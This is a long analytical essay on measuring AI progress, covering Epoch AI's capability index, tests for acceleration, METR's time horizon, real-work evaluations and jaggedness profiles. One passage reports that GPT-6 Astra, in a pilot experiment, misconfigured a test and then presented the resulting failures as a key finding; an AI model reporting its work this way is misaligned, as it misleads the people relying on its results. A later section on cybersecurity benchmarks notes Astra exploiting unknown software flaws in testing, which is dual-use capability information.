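None of these methods can explain why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of the work.

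Benchmark tables look roughly the same whether benchmarks measure several abilities or one general one. AI history has examples resembling both cases. AlphaGo could beat any human at Go but do nothing else, while early language models improved at many tasks at once just by predicting ordinary web text.

Krakauer points out that psychologists had a version of this argument long ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a single general intelligence to explain why people's test scores correlate. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations arise if each test draws on a large sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap. A third possibility, then, is that language models also have many small abilities. Training on one task would help with others to the extent that they use the same abilities, even without a single ability behind them all.

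Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and if one ability governed both coding and advanced mathematics, its models at the time should have been exceptional at mathematics too, but they weren't. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks is perhaps stronger evidence, since in a fully deep world they could save most of that money. But training on those tasks might also be improving performance on many others, which would weaken this evidence.

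Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. In the deep world, they should follow it closely from the start. In the contingent world, they should follow it weakly until developers begin to work on that skill. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. New benchmarks also attract more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

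Developers could run a more direct test by training copies of one model on a single skill and measuring all the others. The small experiments that exist point towards separate abilities, at least in post-training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that reinforcement learning on mathematics hardly changed scores on other subjects. In the leaderboard data, models tuned to follow instructions were 1.82 higher on the ability specific to IFEval but 1.03 lower on the one specific to MuSR. Other people trained these models, so the tuning may not have caused the differences. Extra size, by contrast, mostly raised the general factor, which is closer to what we would expect in the deep world.

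How a smooth trend continues depends on whether general ability is deep or contingent. If it is deep, progress should extend to tasks nobody has trained for. If it is contingent, Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving across the board only while developers can afford to work on each of them. In that case, a slowdown in investment would first affect the skills that earn the least money, and the average could keep rising for some time after those skills stopped improving.

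## What does a capability index add, and can it show that progress has sped up?

If scores on many benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, one number per model can summarise them fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index is built on this idea. It lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks and follow progress over several years, even though a single benchmark may separate the leading models for only a few months. The index depends on some assumptions, and a few of these affect whether progress seems to have sped up.

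### How Epoch AI builds the index

The index starts with this formula, which Epoch AI borrowed from educational testing:

expected score = S(a × (C − D))

S is the S-shaped curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the curve's slope. Epoch AI estimates C, D and a together from the table of scores.

Here are three invented models and three tests, each with a slope of 0.1:

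| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 88% | 50% | not tested |
| Y | not tested | 88% | 50% |
| Z | not tested | not tested | 12% |

With this slope, a score of 88% puts a model 20 points above the test's difficulty, 50% puts it level, and 12% puts it 20 points below. If X is at 100, the easy test is at 80 and the medium test is at 100. Y and the hard test are then both at 120. Z is 20 points below the hard test, at 100. X and Z therefore have equal ratings, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, such as 88% for Z on the easy test.

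A single score can shift several estimates in a chain like this. If Y had scored 83% on the medium test, the estimates for Y, the hard test and Z would all drop by about four points. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The fit also gives each benchmark its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks count for less.

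The formula alone doesn't set the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, which are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because their scores are fixed, these two models have no margin of error, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

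Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing earns zero, and corrects for known faults in the tests. In the first version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers had errors, so a raw score of 40% counts as 70%.

When a model has several settings for reasoning length, the index uses the model's highest score on each benchmark. The mathematics score may come from one setting and the programming score from another, so the index can combine scores that no single setting achieves.

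To limit cherry-picking, Epoch AI relies on scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer. The protection is weaker for older benchmarks such as MMLU and LAMBADA, whose scores come from developers' reports. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because most models have scored near zero on them.

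### Equal scores from opposite profiles

Two models can have the same index and be good at completely different things. Suppose all four of these invented tests have a difficulty of 150:

| Benchmark | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 80% | 20% |
| Geometry | 80% | 20% |
| Office work | 20% | 80% |
| Web browsing | 20% | 80% |

If every slope is 0.1, P's mathematics scores fit a capability of 164 and its other scores fit 136. The best single value is 150 for P and also for Q. The formula then predicts 50% for both models on all four tests, and each prediction is wrong by 30 points. The tie is a fair summary of the average, but it wouldn't help somebody choose a model for algebra.

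Even the tie between P and Q depends on the slopes. If the two mathematics tests had a slope of 0.2 instead, a least-squares fit, the method used in the original version of the index, would put P at 152.3 and Q at 147.7. P would lead by 4.6 points, or about four months of progress at the recent pace, with no change in any test score. Steeper tests have more influence on the fit because a small change in capability makes a large difference to the predicted score. Real slopes vary even more than in this example, from 0.08 on WeirdML to 0.21 on ARC-AGI.

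The differences between predicted and actual scores are therefore worth keeping. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The separate indices for mathematics and software recover some of this information. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general index of 155 whose mathematics results are typical of a model at 160.

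### Duplicate tests and missing scores

The index also depends on which benchmarks people have built and reported. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. This collection, WildScores, covers only 10.3% of the possible configuration-benchmark pairs, or about 15 scores per configuration.

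They took one benchmark, added four exact copies of it, recalculated the ranking and counted how many places each model moved. They repeated this with eight different benchmarks. Since the copies contain no new information, a good method should not change the ranking.

| Method | Average movement, in places |
|---|---|
| Plain average of standardised scores | 5.91 |
| S-shaped curves, every listing weighted equally | 1.95 |
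| S-shaped curves, similar listings sharing their weight | 0.63 |

The last method, which Lin and Lin call Balance of Benchmarks, compares written descriptions of the benchmarks and gives less weight to those that closely resemble others. A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1, and five identical ones get one-fifth each. Even with this method, one model moved 44 places.

Exact copies are an extreme case. Two similar benchmarks usually have different questions, so the second adds some new evidence. But near-duplicates are common. Epoch AI's list includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as well as OSWorld and its successor, OSWorld 2.0. A developer that is strong on one of these kinds of task gains a little each time somebody publishes a new version.

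Missing scores can undo the correction. If five identical tests share one unit of weight, a model with a result on only one of them gets a fifth of the weight that a model with results on all five gets. When only a quarter of the models tested on the original also had scores on the copies, shared weights did slightly worse than equal weights, moving models by 0.76 places instead of 0.68. Gaps of this size are normal in WildScores, where typically only about 36% of the models with a score on one benchmark also had a score on the benchmark most similar to it.

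Lin and Lin solved this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the tests it had taken. The average movement then fell to 0.15 places.

They also compared an index built from ten well-known benchmarks with one built from the full collection, checking how well each ranking matched results on benchmarks they had held back. Among models with at least three scores on the ten benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.80 with the ten and 0.84 with the full collection. Sharing weight between similar tests made the index more stable but made no clear difference to how well it predicted the held-back results.

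A plain average of standardised scores did nearly as well, at 0.83. In a larger group of models, many with fewer scores, the average reached 0.77 and the S-shaped curves reached 0.80. The curves therefore help more when more scores are missing, but a plain average already contains much of the information in an index.

Small gaps at the top of any index should carry little weight. In one mid-2026 version of its index, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. In September, Fable 5 was ahead, by 162.5 to 161.7. Both models had been out since June or earlier, but new data and a new fit reversed their order.

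The Artificial Analysis index has changed more. OpenAI's launch table listed GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put both at 53 in its September write-up. The September scores are much lower, so they probably come from a newer version of the index, in which the 4.5-point gap between the two models disappeared.

### Eight curves and four measures

Rankings use the index at one moment, but its main attraction is that it shows a trend over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up on four measures: the general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (a measure based on task length), an index made only from mathematics benchmarks, and one made from WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

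The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. Three of these were a straight line, a pair of straight lines (one for reasoning models and one for all others), and a line that could bend once. The other five grew steadily steeper. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to the early models, predicting the later ones, then adding one more model to the early group and repeating this. For the general index, the early group initially ended in June 2024. Epoch AI compared the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each early group ended.

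The index values published in September 2026 are enough to work through one round. Take the models that set a record up to GPT-5, in August 2025, and predict the records of the following six months. The single line is fitted to every record since GPT-4, and the reasoning line only to those since o1-mini, OpenAI's small early reasoning model:

| Model | Actual index | Single line | Reasoning line |
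|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |

The root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, is 1.8 points for the single line and 1.4 for the reasoning line. The difference is small, and one round is weak evidence. Over all the rounds, Epoch AI found that the pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

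On any one of those measures, though, several of the steepening curves also predicted well. This leaves the future pace of progress very uncertain, because two straight lines mean that progress changed pace once, while a steepening curve means it will keep getting faster.

Release schedules could also have distorted the result. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the longest lead since then, o1's, lasted a little over three months. More frequent releases produce more records even if the underlying pace is constant. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in the days between records with a sloping line, and reached the same broad conclusion each time.

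I find two other weaknesses harder to remove.

The pair of lines benefits from hindsight, since nobody choosing a curve in June 2024 would have known to separate reasoning models from the rest. The index values also come from a fit to all the data, so later results influenced the scale used to score the early forecasts.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seems to date the change too early. It found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. But it used a trend line that could change slope and not jump, and such a line has to bend early to fit a jump. The two September 2026 trend lines, if extended, cross in about February 2024, so Epoch's April date is reasonably consistent with a jump in September 2024.

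### Is the speed-up specific to mathematics and programming?

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on WeirdML's setup, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected.

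The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. A computer can check an answer to a mathematics problem or run a program against tests, so these subjects suit reinforcement learning. It is much harder to check automatically whether a legal memo is good. Epoch AI accepts that progress on tasks that are hard to check may not have sped up in the same way.

WeirdML is also a programming test, so subject alone can't explain the difference. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, the difference depends on how closely a test resembles the tasks developers train on. That would be consistent with Epoch AI's "contingent" world of separate abilities. But one benchmark with a short history is weak evidence for it, and the obvious next step is to fit the same eight curves to several long-running tests of work that computers can't easily mark.

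### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits this curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = S(a × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is the same as the one behind the index, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The important difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

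The two measures agree closely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year multiplies the horizon by about seven each year, and a gain of 6 points multiplies it by 2.3.

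So the same progress appears as a straight line on the index and a steeply accelerating curve when measured in minutes. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. In minutes, that gain was larger than all earlier progress. On the index it was 5 points, a quarter of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

### Scales without natural units

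Neither chart can show whether progress is steady or exponential. An extra minute of task length may not always represent the same gain in ability. The time people need seems to multiply as tasks get harder for them, so a model that improves at a steady pace could have an exponentially growing time horizon. But one can also argue that employers pay for time, in which case the exponential curve is the one that matters.

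The S-shaped curve determines the spacing of the index. Using the usual curve means assuming that going from 27% to 50% on any benchmark is the same gain as going from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well, but they would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain on the index should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm that.

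This is a serious problem for claims about gradual acceleration, because relabelling the axis can turn a straight line into a curve. It is less serious for claims about a sudden change of pace. Any smooth relabelling multiplies the pace just before and just after the change by the same factor, so a doubling of the pace still appears as a doubling. A false break would appear only if the scale itself changed abruptly at the level of ability that the leading models had reached in 2024.

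Unfortunately, that could have happened. In 2024 researchers began releasing many harder benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which tend to have steeper slopes than the older ones. Suppose scores on knowledge tests rise by 4 points a year and scores on reasoning tests by 14, and neither pace ever changes. An index with 80% knowledge tests and 20% reasoning tests would rise by:

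0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6 points a year

If new benchmarks then made the index measure only reasoning, it would rise by 14 points a year. Epoch AI reports these same two rates, but in this example the index speeds up without any model improving faster at anything.

METR's measure could have a similar fault. Its shortest tasks are single steps that take people a few seconds, while its longer ones need many steps in a row. Small gains in reliability matter much more over many steps, so scores could start rising faster when models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. The trend steepens near that point. The two measures might therefore agree because they share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that progress has sped up.

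The mathematics index is a partial check, because it never contained knowledge tests and it sped up anyway. It isn't a complete one, since its later benchmarks are also steeper than its earliest. Better evidence comes from pairs of closely related models in the September data:

| Without reasoning | Index | With reasoning | Index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
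| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |

The models in each pair came out within a few weeks of each other, so a gradual change in the benchmarks can't explain the differences. (The first difference is 5.7, not 5.8, because of rounding.) The differences are roughly in line with the 4.7-point jump between Epoch AI's two trend lines in September 2024, though the Gemini difference is much smaller. A mix of benchmarks that favours reasoning would still exaggerate the jump.

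These pairs provide no evidence about the faster pace that followed, so it is less certain than the jump. One test would be to look at companies that reached the same level of ability after the leaders. If the apparent speedup comes from a fault in the scale, every company should seem to speed up at the same index value, whenever it gets there. If it comes from a new training method, each company should speed up when it adopts the method, whatever its index value.

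### When one model is above the line

Epoch AI's September analysis covers models released up to 13 August 2026. These were the leading scores, with the value of the trend line for record-setting models on each release date:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 162.0 |
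| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 163.7 |

No model beat Fable 5 in the nine weeks after its release. That is only weak evidence of a slowdown, since the next record after o1 came 15 weeks later and the trend then continued. GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 models came out too late for this analysis. If the trend has continued, a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026 should score about 168.8, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0.

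That interval is wide enough to limit what we can learn from a single model. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But after three months at double the pace, the leading model would be only 3.5 points above the old line, still within the prediction interval, which extends five or six points above it. Detecting a change that quickly would take several models that all scored above the old line. The simulations also assumed that the pace changed once and abruptly, which may not be true of real progress.

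In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that an internal capability index for its models had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company attributed Argon's score to more computing power and organisational investment.

A point above the line could be ordinary scatter, a one-off step up, or the start of a faster trend. Google DeepMind's explanation suggests a step, unless the company keeps increasing its investment at the new rate. Argon's score alone fits all three, but the next model's score could help tell them apart. Suppose a model is 3 points above a line that rises by 14 points a year. Three months later, its successor should be back near the line if the first result was scatter, still about 3 points above it if there was a step, and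 about 6.5 points above it if the pace has doubled.

The public index has had two small cases of this kind. Both o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro were about 1.6 points above the trend line when they came out, and the next record after each was within about half a point of the line. These jumps look like scatter, though Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models, which pulls the line towards them.

Outsiders can't run the same check on a company's private index. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has one that adapts Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal data to the public data, so the values of the two indexes can't be compared directly, and a bend could appear in one index but not the other even if neither company made a mistake.

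## Can models that tie on an index differ at real work, and which evidence should decide?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 shared the top of Epoch AI's capability index. That month, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported how these two and four other models did on work taken from Epoch AI's own staff. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a wide gap for models with roughly equal index scores. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

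### Real tasks at one employer

The test followed an October round with slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

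Epoch AI staff grade the work by hand against a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the items, and only 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that a model at 65% isn't necessarily 65% of the way there, because it may be meeting the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that could meet many rubric items and still have a worthless conclusion.

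One model can lead another by 17 points even if neither passes a single task. Suppose a task has 20 items, and a model must meet all of them to pass. If it meets each item independently, a model that meets 65% of items would pass about once in 5,000 tries, and one that meets 82% would pass about once in 50. At 95% it would pass 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Real items aren't independent, so models would probably pass a few tasks at lower item scores than this calculation implies. But the number of tasks passed will tend to stay near zero while the average item score climbs, and then rise quickly.

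Part of the zero also comes from how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing the tasks that models can do leaves the ones they fail. The standard is also demanding, though in November two Claude models reached the level that Epoch AI expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

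The lead depends on few tasks. With 11 tasks, as in October, an average lead of 17 points would be statistically significant if the leads on single tasks had a standard deviation below about 25 points. If tasks in the same area tend to favour the same model, there are only five independent comparisons, and the limit falls to about 14 points. With one attempt per task, a standard deviation of 20 points, between these two limits, would be unsurprising, so the lead is good but not overwhelming evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at Epoch AI's work.

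More tasks from Epoch AI would settle that question but show little about other workplaces. A claim about employers in general would rest on this one study, which can't show how much the lead varies between employers.

Another set of work tasks put the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, a benchmark of 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. It covers 11 fields where they expect the most advanced models to earn the most money, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they called it bad at software engineering. The best model at GDPx's launch scored only 12%, so small differences near the bottom of the scale may decide the ranking. The two results could still both be right, because designing a clear chart for Epoch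 AI and designing a chip are different jobs.

The hand grading does cover requirements that the index mostly leaves out. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks a computer can mark, and METR's *Research Update* (2025) argues that this can make models look more useful than they are. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that take people about an hour, but in METR's experiment with working programmers, AI tools slowed them down on tasks of similar length. METR suggests this happened because much of the programmers' work has requirements that automatic tests don't check. Such requirements may also explain why OpenAI could advertise "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* while Epoch AI's staff would have sent all of the model's work back.

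### Uneven results inside one company

Success rates can differ much more between tasks than between leading models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are models that write and run software to carry out a task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

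Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

In log-odds, going from 23% to 46% is a gain of 1.05 in seven months. The gap between the agents' success rates on serving code (25%) and monitoring (79%) is 2.42, so at that pace they would need roughly 16 months to close it. Two teams in the same company, using the same agents in the same week, could therefore honestly report levels of AI progress that seem more than a year apart.

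Each rate should be treated as evidence only about its own kind of task. The 25% is for model-serving code, a specialised kind of programming where speed and hardware matter a great deal, though *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented it as a weakness in core software engineering.

The overall success rate also depends on what people delegate. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, 40% monitoring and 60% serving code, the overall rate would be 47%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October. Such a change could bias the rate in either direction, since people who come to trust an agent often give it harder work.

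With results this uneven, the weight each one deserves depends on the decision.

### Forecasting general progress

Forecasts of how capable the best models will be next year should rely mostly on the trend. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a fair example. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted without Astra, gives 165 or 166 for a record-setting model released that month. Lee put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October the index listed it at 169, and Claude Fable 5.1 had also moved up, from 164 to 166. The forecast was therefore off by zero to four points, depending on the version of the index.

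A forecaster who followed only one test could have seen either stagnation or a very large gain when Astra launched, depending on the test. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra gained 1.4 points over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the programming test DeepSWE and 42.2 points on Terminal-Bench Science.

Epoch AI's work test is also a poor basis for estimating the rate of progress. The best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% in mid-December. That extrapolation is unreliable because both samples are small and the items that models still miss are probably the hardest. The test is more useful for interpreting the trend. A capability index has no natural unit, so a forecast of 180 means little by itself. It means more alongside the finding that models near 169 still couldn't do one research organisation's work unaided.

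### Choosing a model for a job

Buyers can often choose better by looking at results on tasks like their own than by relying on the index. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 on mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that chose by overall score would have bought the weaker model for its purposes.

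How well models do the buyer's own work is even better evidence. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* recommends choosing tasks that people do regularly, testing how well AI handles them, and repeating the test as models improve.

Such a test needn't be large. Suppose a law firm has two models each do the same 30 past jobs, and a lawyer who doesn't know which model did which accepts or rejects the results. Both models get the same verdict on 15 jobs. Of the other 15, only model A's work is accepted on 12, and only model B's on three. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the firm has decent evidence for choosing A, regardless of their index scores. The firm should still use a lawyer to judge the work, because a model may be a poor judge of its own results. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better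 human work.

When a buyer's own test is small, the buyer should still give the index some weight. Suppose a company's work resembles Epoch AI's and the 17-point gap has a standard error of 9 points. If models with equal index scores typically differ by 9 points on a particular kind of work, partial pooling halves the gap, so the company should expect Fable 5.2 to lead by 8 or 9 points, which may not justify a higher price.

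### Judging danger

Averages are least useful for judging danger, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs it to be good at only one harmful thing. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9. But on the version of ExploitBench built from recent software flaws, Astra's score was seven times Sol's. During the test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework.

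Repeated attempts also matter here because an attacker who fails can usually try again. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its failures had been due only to chance, four attempts would have solved 96%, so most of the tasks it failed were probably too hard for it. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

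OpenAI ran its exploit tests without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, and Astra refused to write such attacks for those users at launch. A high score in a dangerous field is a reason to check the safeguards and limit access, but it isn't enough to determine how likely harm is.

Safeguards are much easier to remove from models that anyone can download, and the developer can't withdraw a copy. Mantell and Stewart report an index made only from cybersecurity tests. The best downloadable model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on it in October, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. A bank planning its defences could reasonably assume that attackers will have unrestricted use of abilities that were new about half a year earlier. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so the lag could be somewhat longer or shorter.

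General ability can affect how dangerous a model is. A model that knows a lot of biology but can't plan may be of little use to someone without training. But an expert could supply the missing planning, so a low average score is weak reassurance when the model has the dangerous skill that people lack.

### Relying on a model without supervision

The lowest scores matter most for reliability because a process can fail at its weakest step. Suppose a job requires an agent both to monitor a training run and to write serving code, with OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25%. If the two steps are independent, the agent completes the whole job 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25), although its average success rate per step is 52%. An agent that succeeded 52% of the time at each step would complete the job 27% of the time. Making the first agent perfect at monitoring would raise its completion rate only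 to 25%, while raising its success rate on serving code to 50% would double its completion rate to about 40%.

The same score can also look very different to an attacker and to a customer. Astra's 88% on SRE-Bench rises to 99.2% if one success in four attempts is enough, as it might be for an attacker. It would fall to 60% for a customer who needed four successes in a row, if every task were equally hard.

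How much a weakness matters depends partly on whether anybody notices the failure. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a demanding 1941 literature course as an enjoyable website. Checks found no major factual errors, but the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being prompted, but did not detect any of them unprompted. This weakness is minor if a supervisor reviews the work, but students would get the joyless version if nobody did.

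Low scores need checking before anyone acts on them, because the lowest and highest of many results both tend to be partly luck. Retesting the weakest field on new questions takes little work compared with building a process around a weakness that may not exist.

### Reporting how uneven a model is

If different decisions depend on different benchmark results, developers could publish more than an average score. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a profile of a model's strengths and weaknesses and a single number for how uneven they are. People call a model jagged when it is superb at some tasks and poor at others that most people find easy.

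The proposal starts with a choice of categories. These can be mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the tasks people actually use models for. For each task i, the model's score x is then compared with human performance:

z_i = (x_i − human average) / human standard deviation

A limit of 3 in either direction keeps one superhuman result from swamping the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z values across tasks. Morris and colleagues work through two Google models on a mathematics competition, AIME, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

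| Model | Mathematics, z | Visual puzzles, z | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both, and its performance on the two is more even because it improved more where it had been weak. The average alone would not show that the gap had narrowed.

J is an awkward measure because it depends on each test's maximum score and on which people the models are compared with. AIME has a maximum of 15 points, a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so a model can score at most 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles the maximum is 1.57. A model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47, and every model that approaches those ceilings will seem to be getting smoother. AIME's entrants are strong mathematics students. If ordinary adults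 were the comparison and Gemini 3 Pro hit the limit of 3 in mathematics, its J would rise from 0.91 to 1.27 with no change in the model.

J also can't distinguish a model that is excellent at one thing and good at another from one that is poor at one thing and terrible at another. Morris and colleagues accept that a single value loses detail, and they want readers to have the profile and the general level as well. They treat the general level as a floor, meaning what the model can do across tasks, with peaks above it. For safety, they would track both the floor and the peaks, because a peak can be dangerous by itself and a rising floor makes it more likely that a model can combine several skills in a complicated plan.

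They also hypothesize that uneven models will tend to assist workers, who can cover the gaps, while smoother models could replace workers quite suddenly once the models become cheaper than people. The rubric arithmetic is consistent with this, because every task still requires a person if the model misses a few items each time.

### The case for a single number

There is still a good case for judging models by one number. Much of the variation between models is shared across benchmarks. Differences within a model's profile are smaller and noisier, and people are quick to find meaning in them. If a model is equally good at ten fields and each z value has a standard error of 0.2, its highest and lowest z values will still differ by about 0.6 on average, so a chart will show strengths and weaknesses that the model doesn't have.

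Profiles also let developers choose which results to publicize. A company whose model is scored in ten fields can nearly always announce a record in one of them, while an index with a fixed method removes that choice. Many people who need to judge models, such as a government official deciding how much attention AI deserves, have no particular task in mind. Forecasters need a measure that stays comparable for years, but the skills people care about keep changing.

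These arguments justify keeping the index score and giving it the most weight in forecasts, but not publishing it alone. The official who saw only Astra's gain of 0.3 would have missed a sevenfold increase in its success at attacking new software flaws, and an error margin on the index would not have revealed it. Most of the objections to profiles concern noise and selective reporting, and developers could largely answer them by choosing the fields before testing and publishing an error margin for each.
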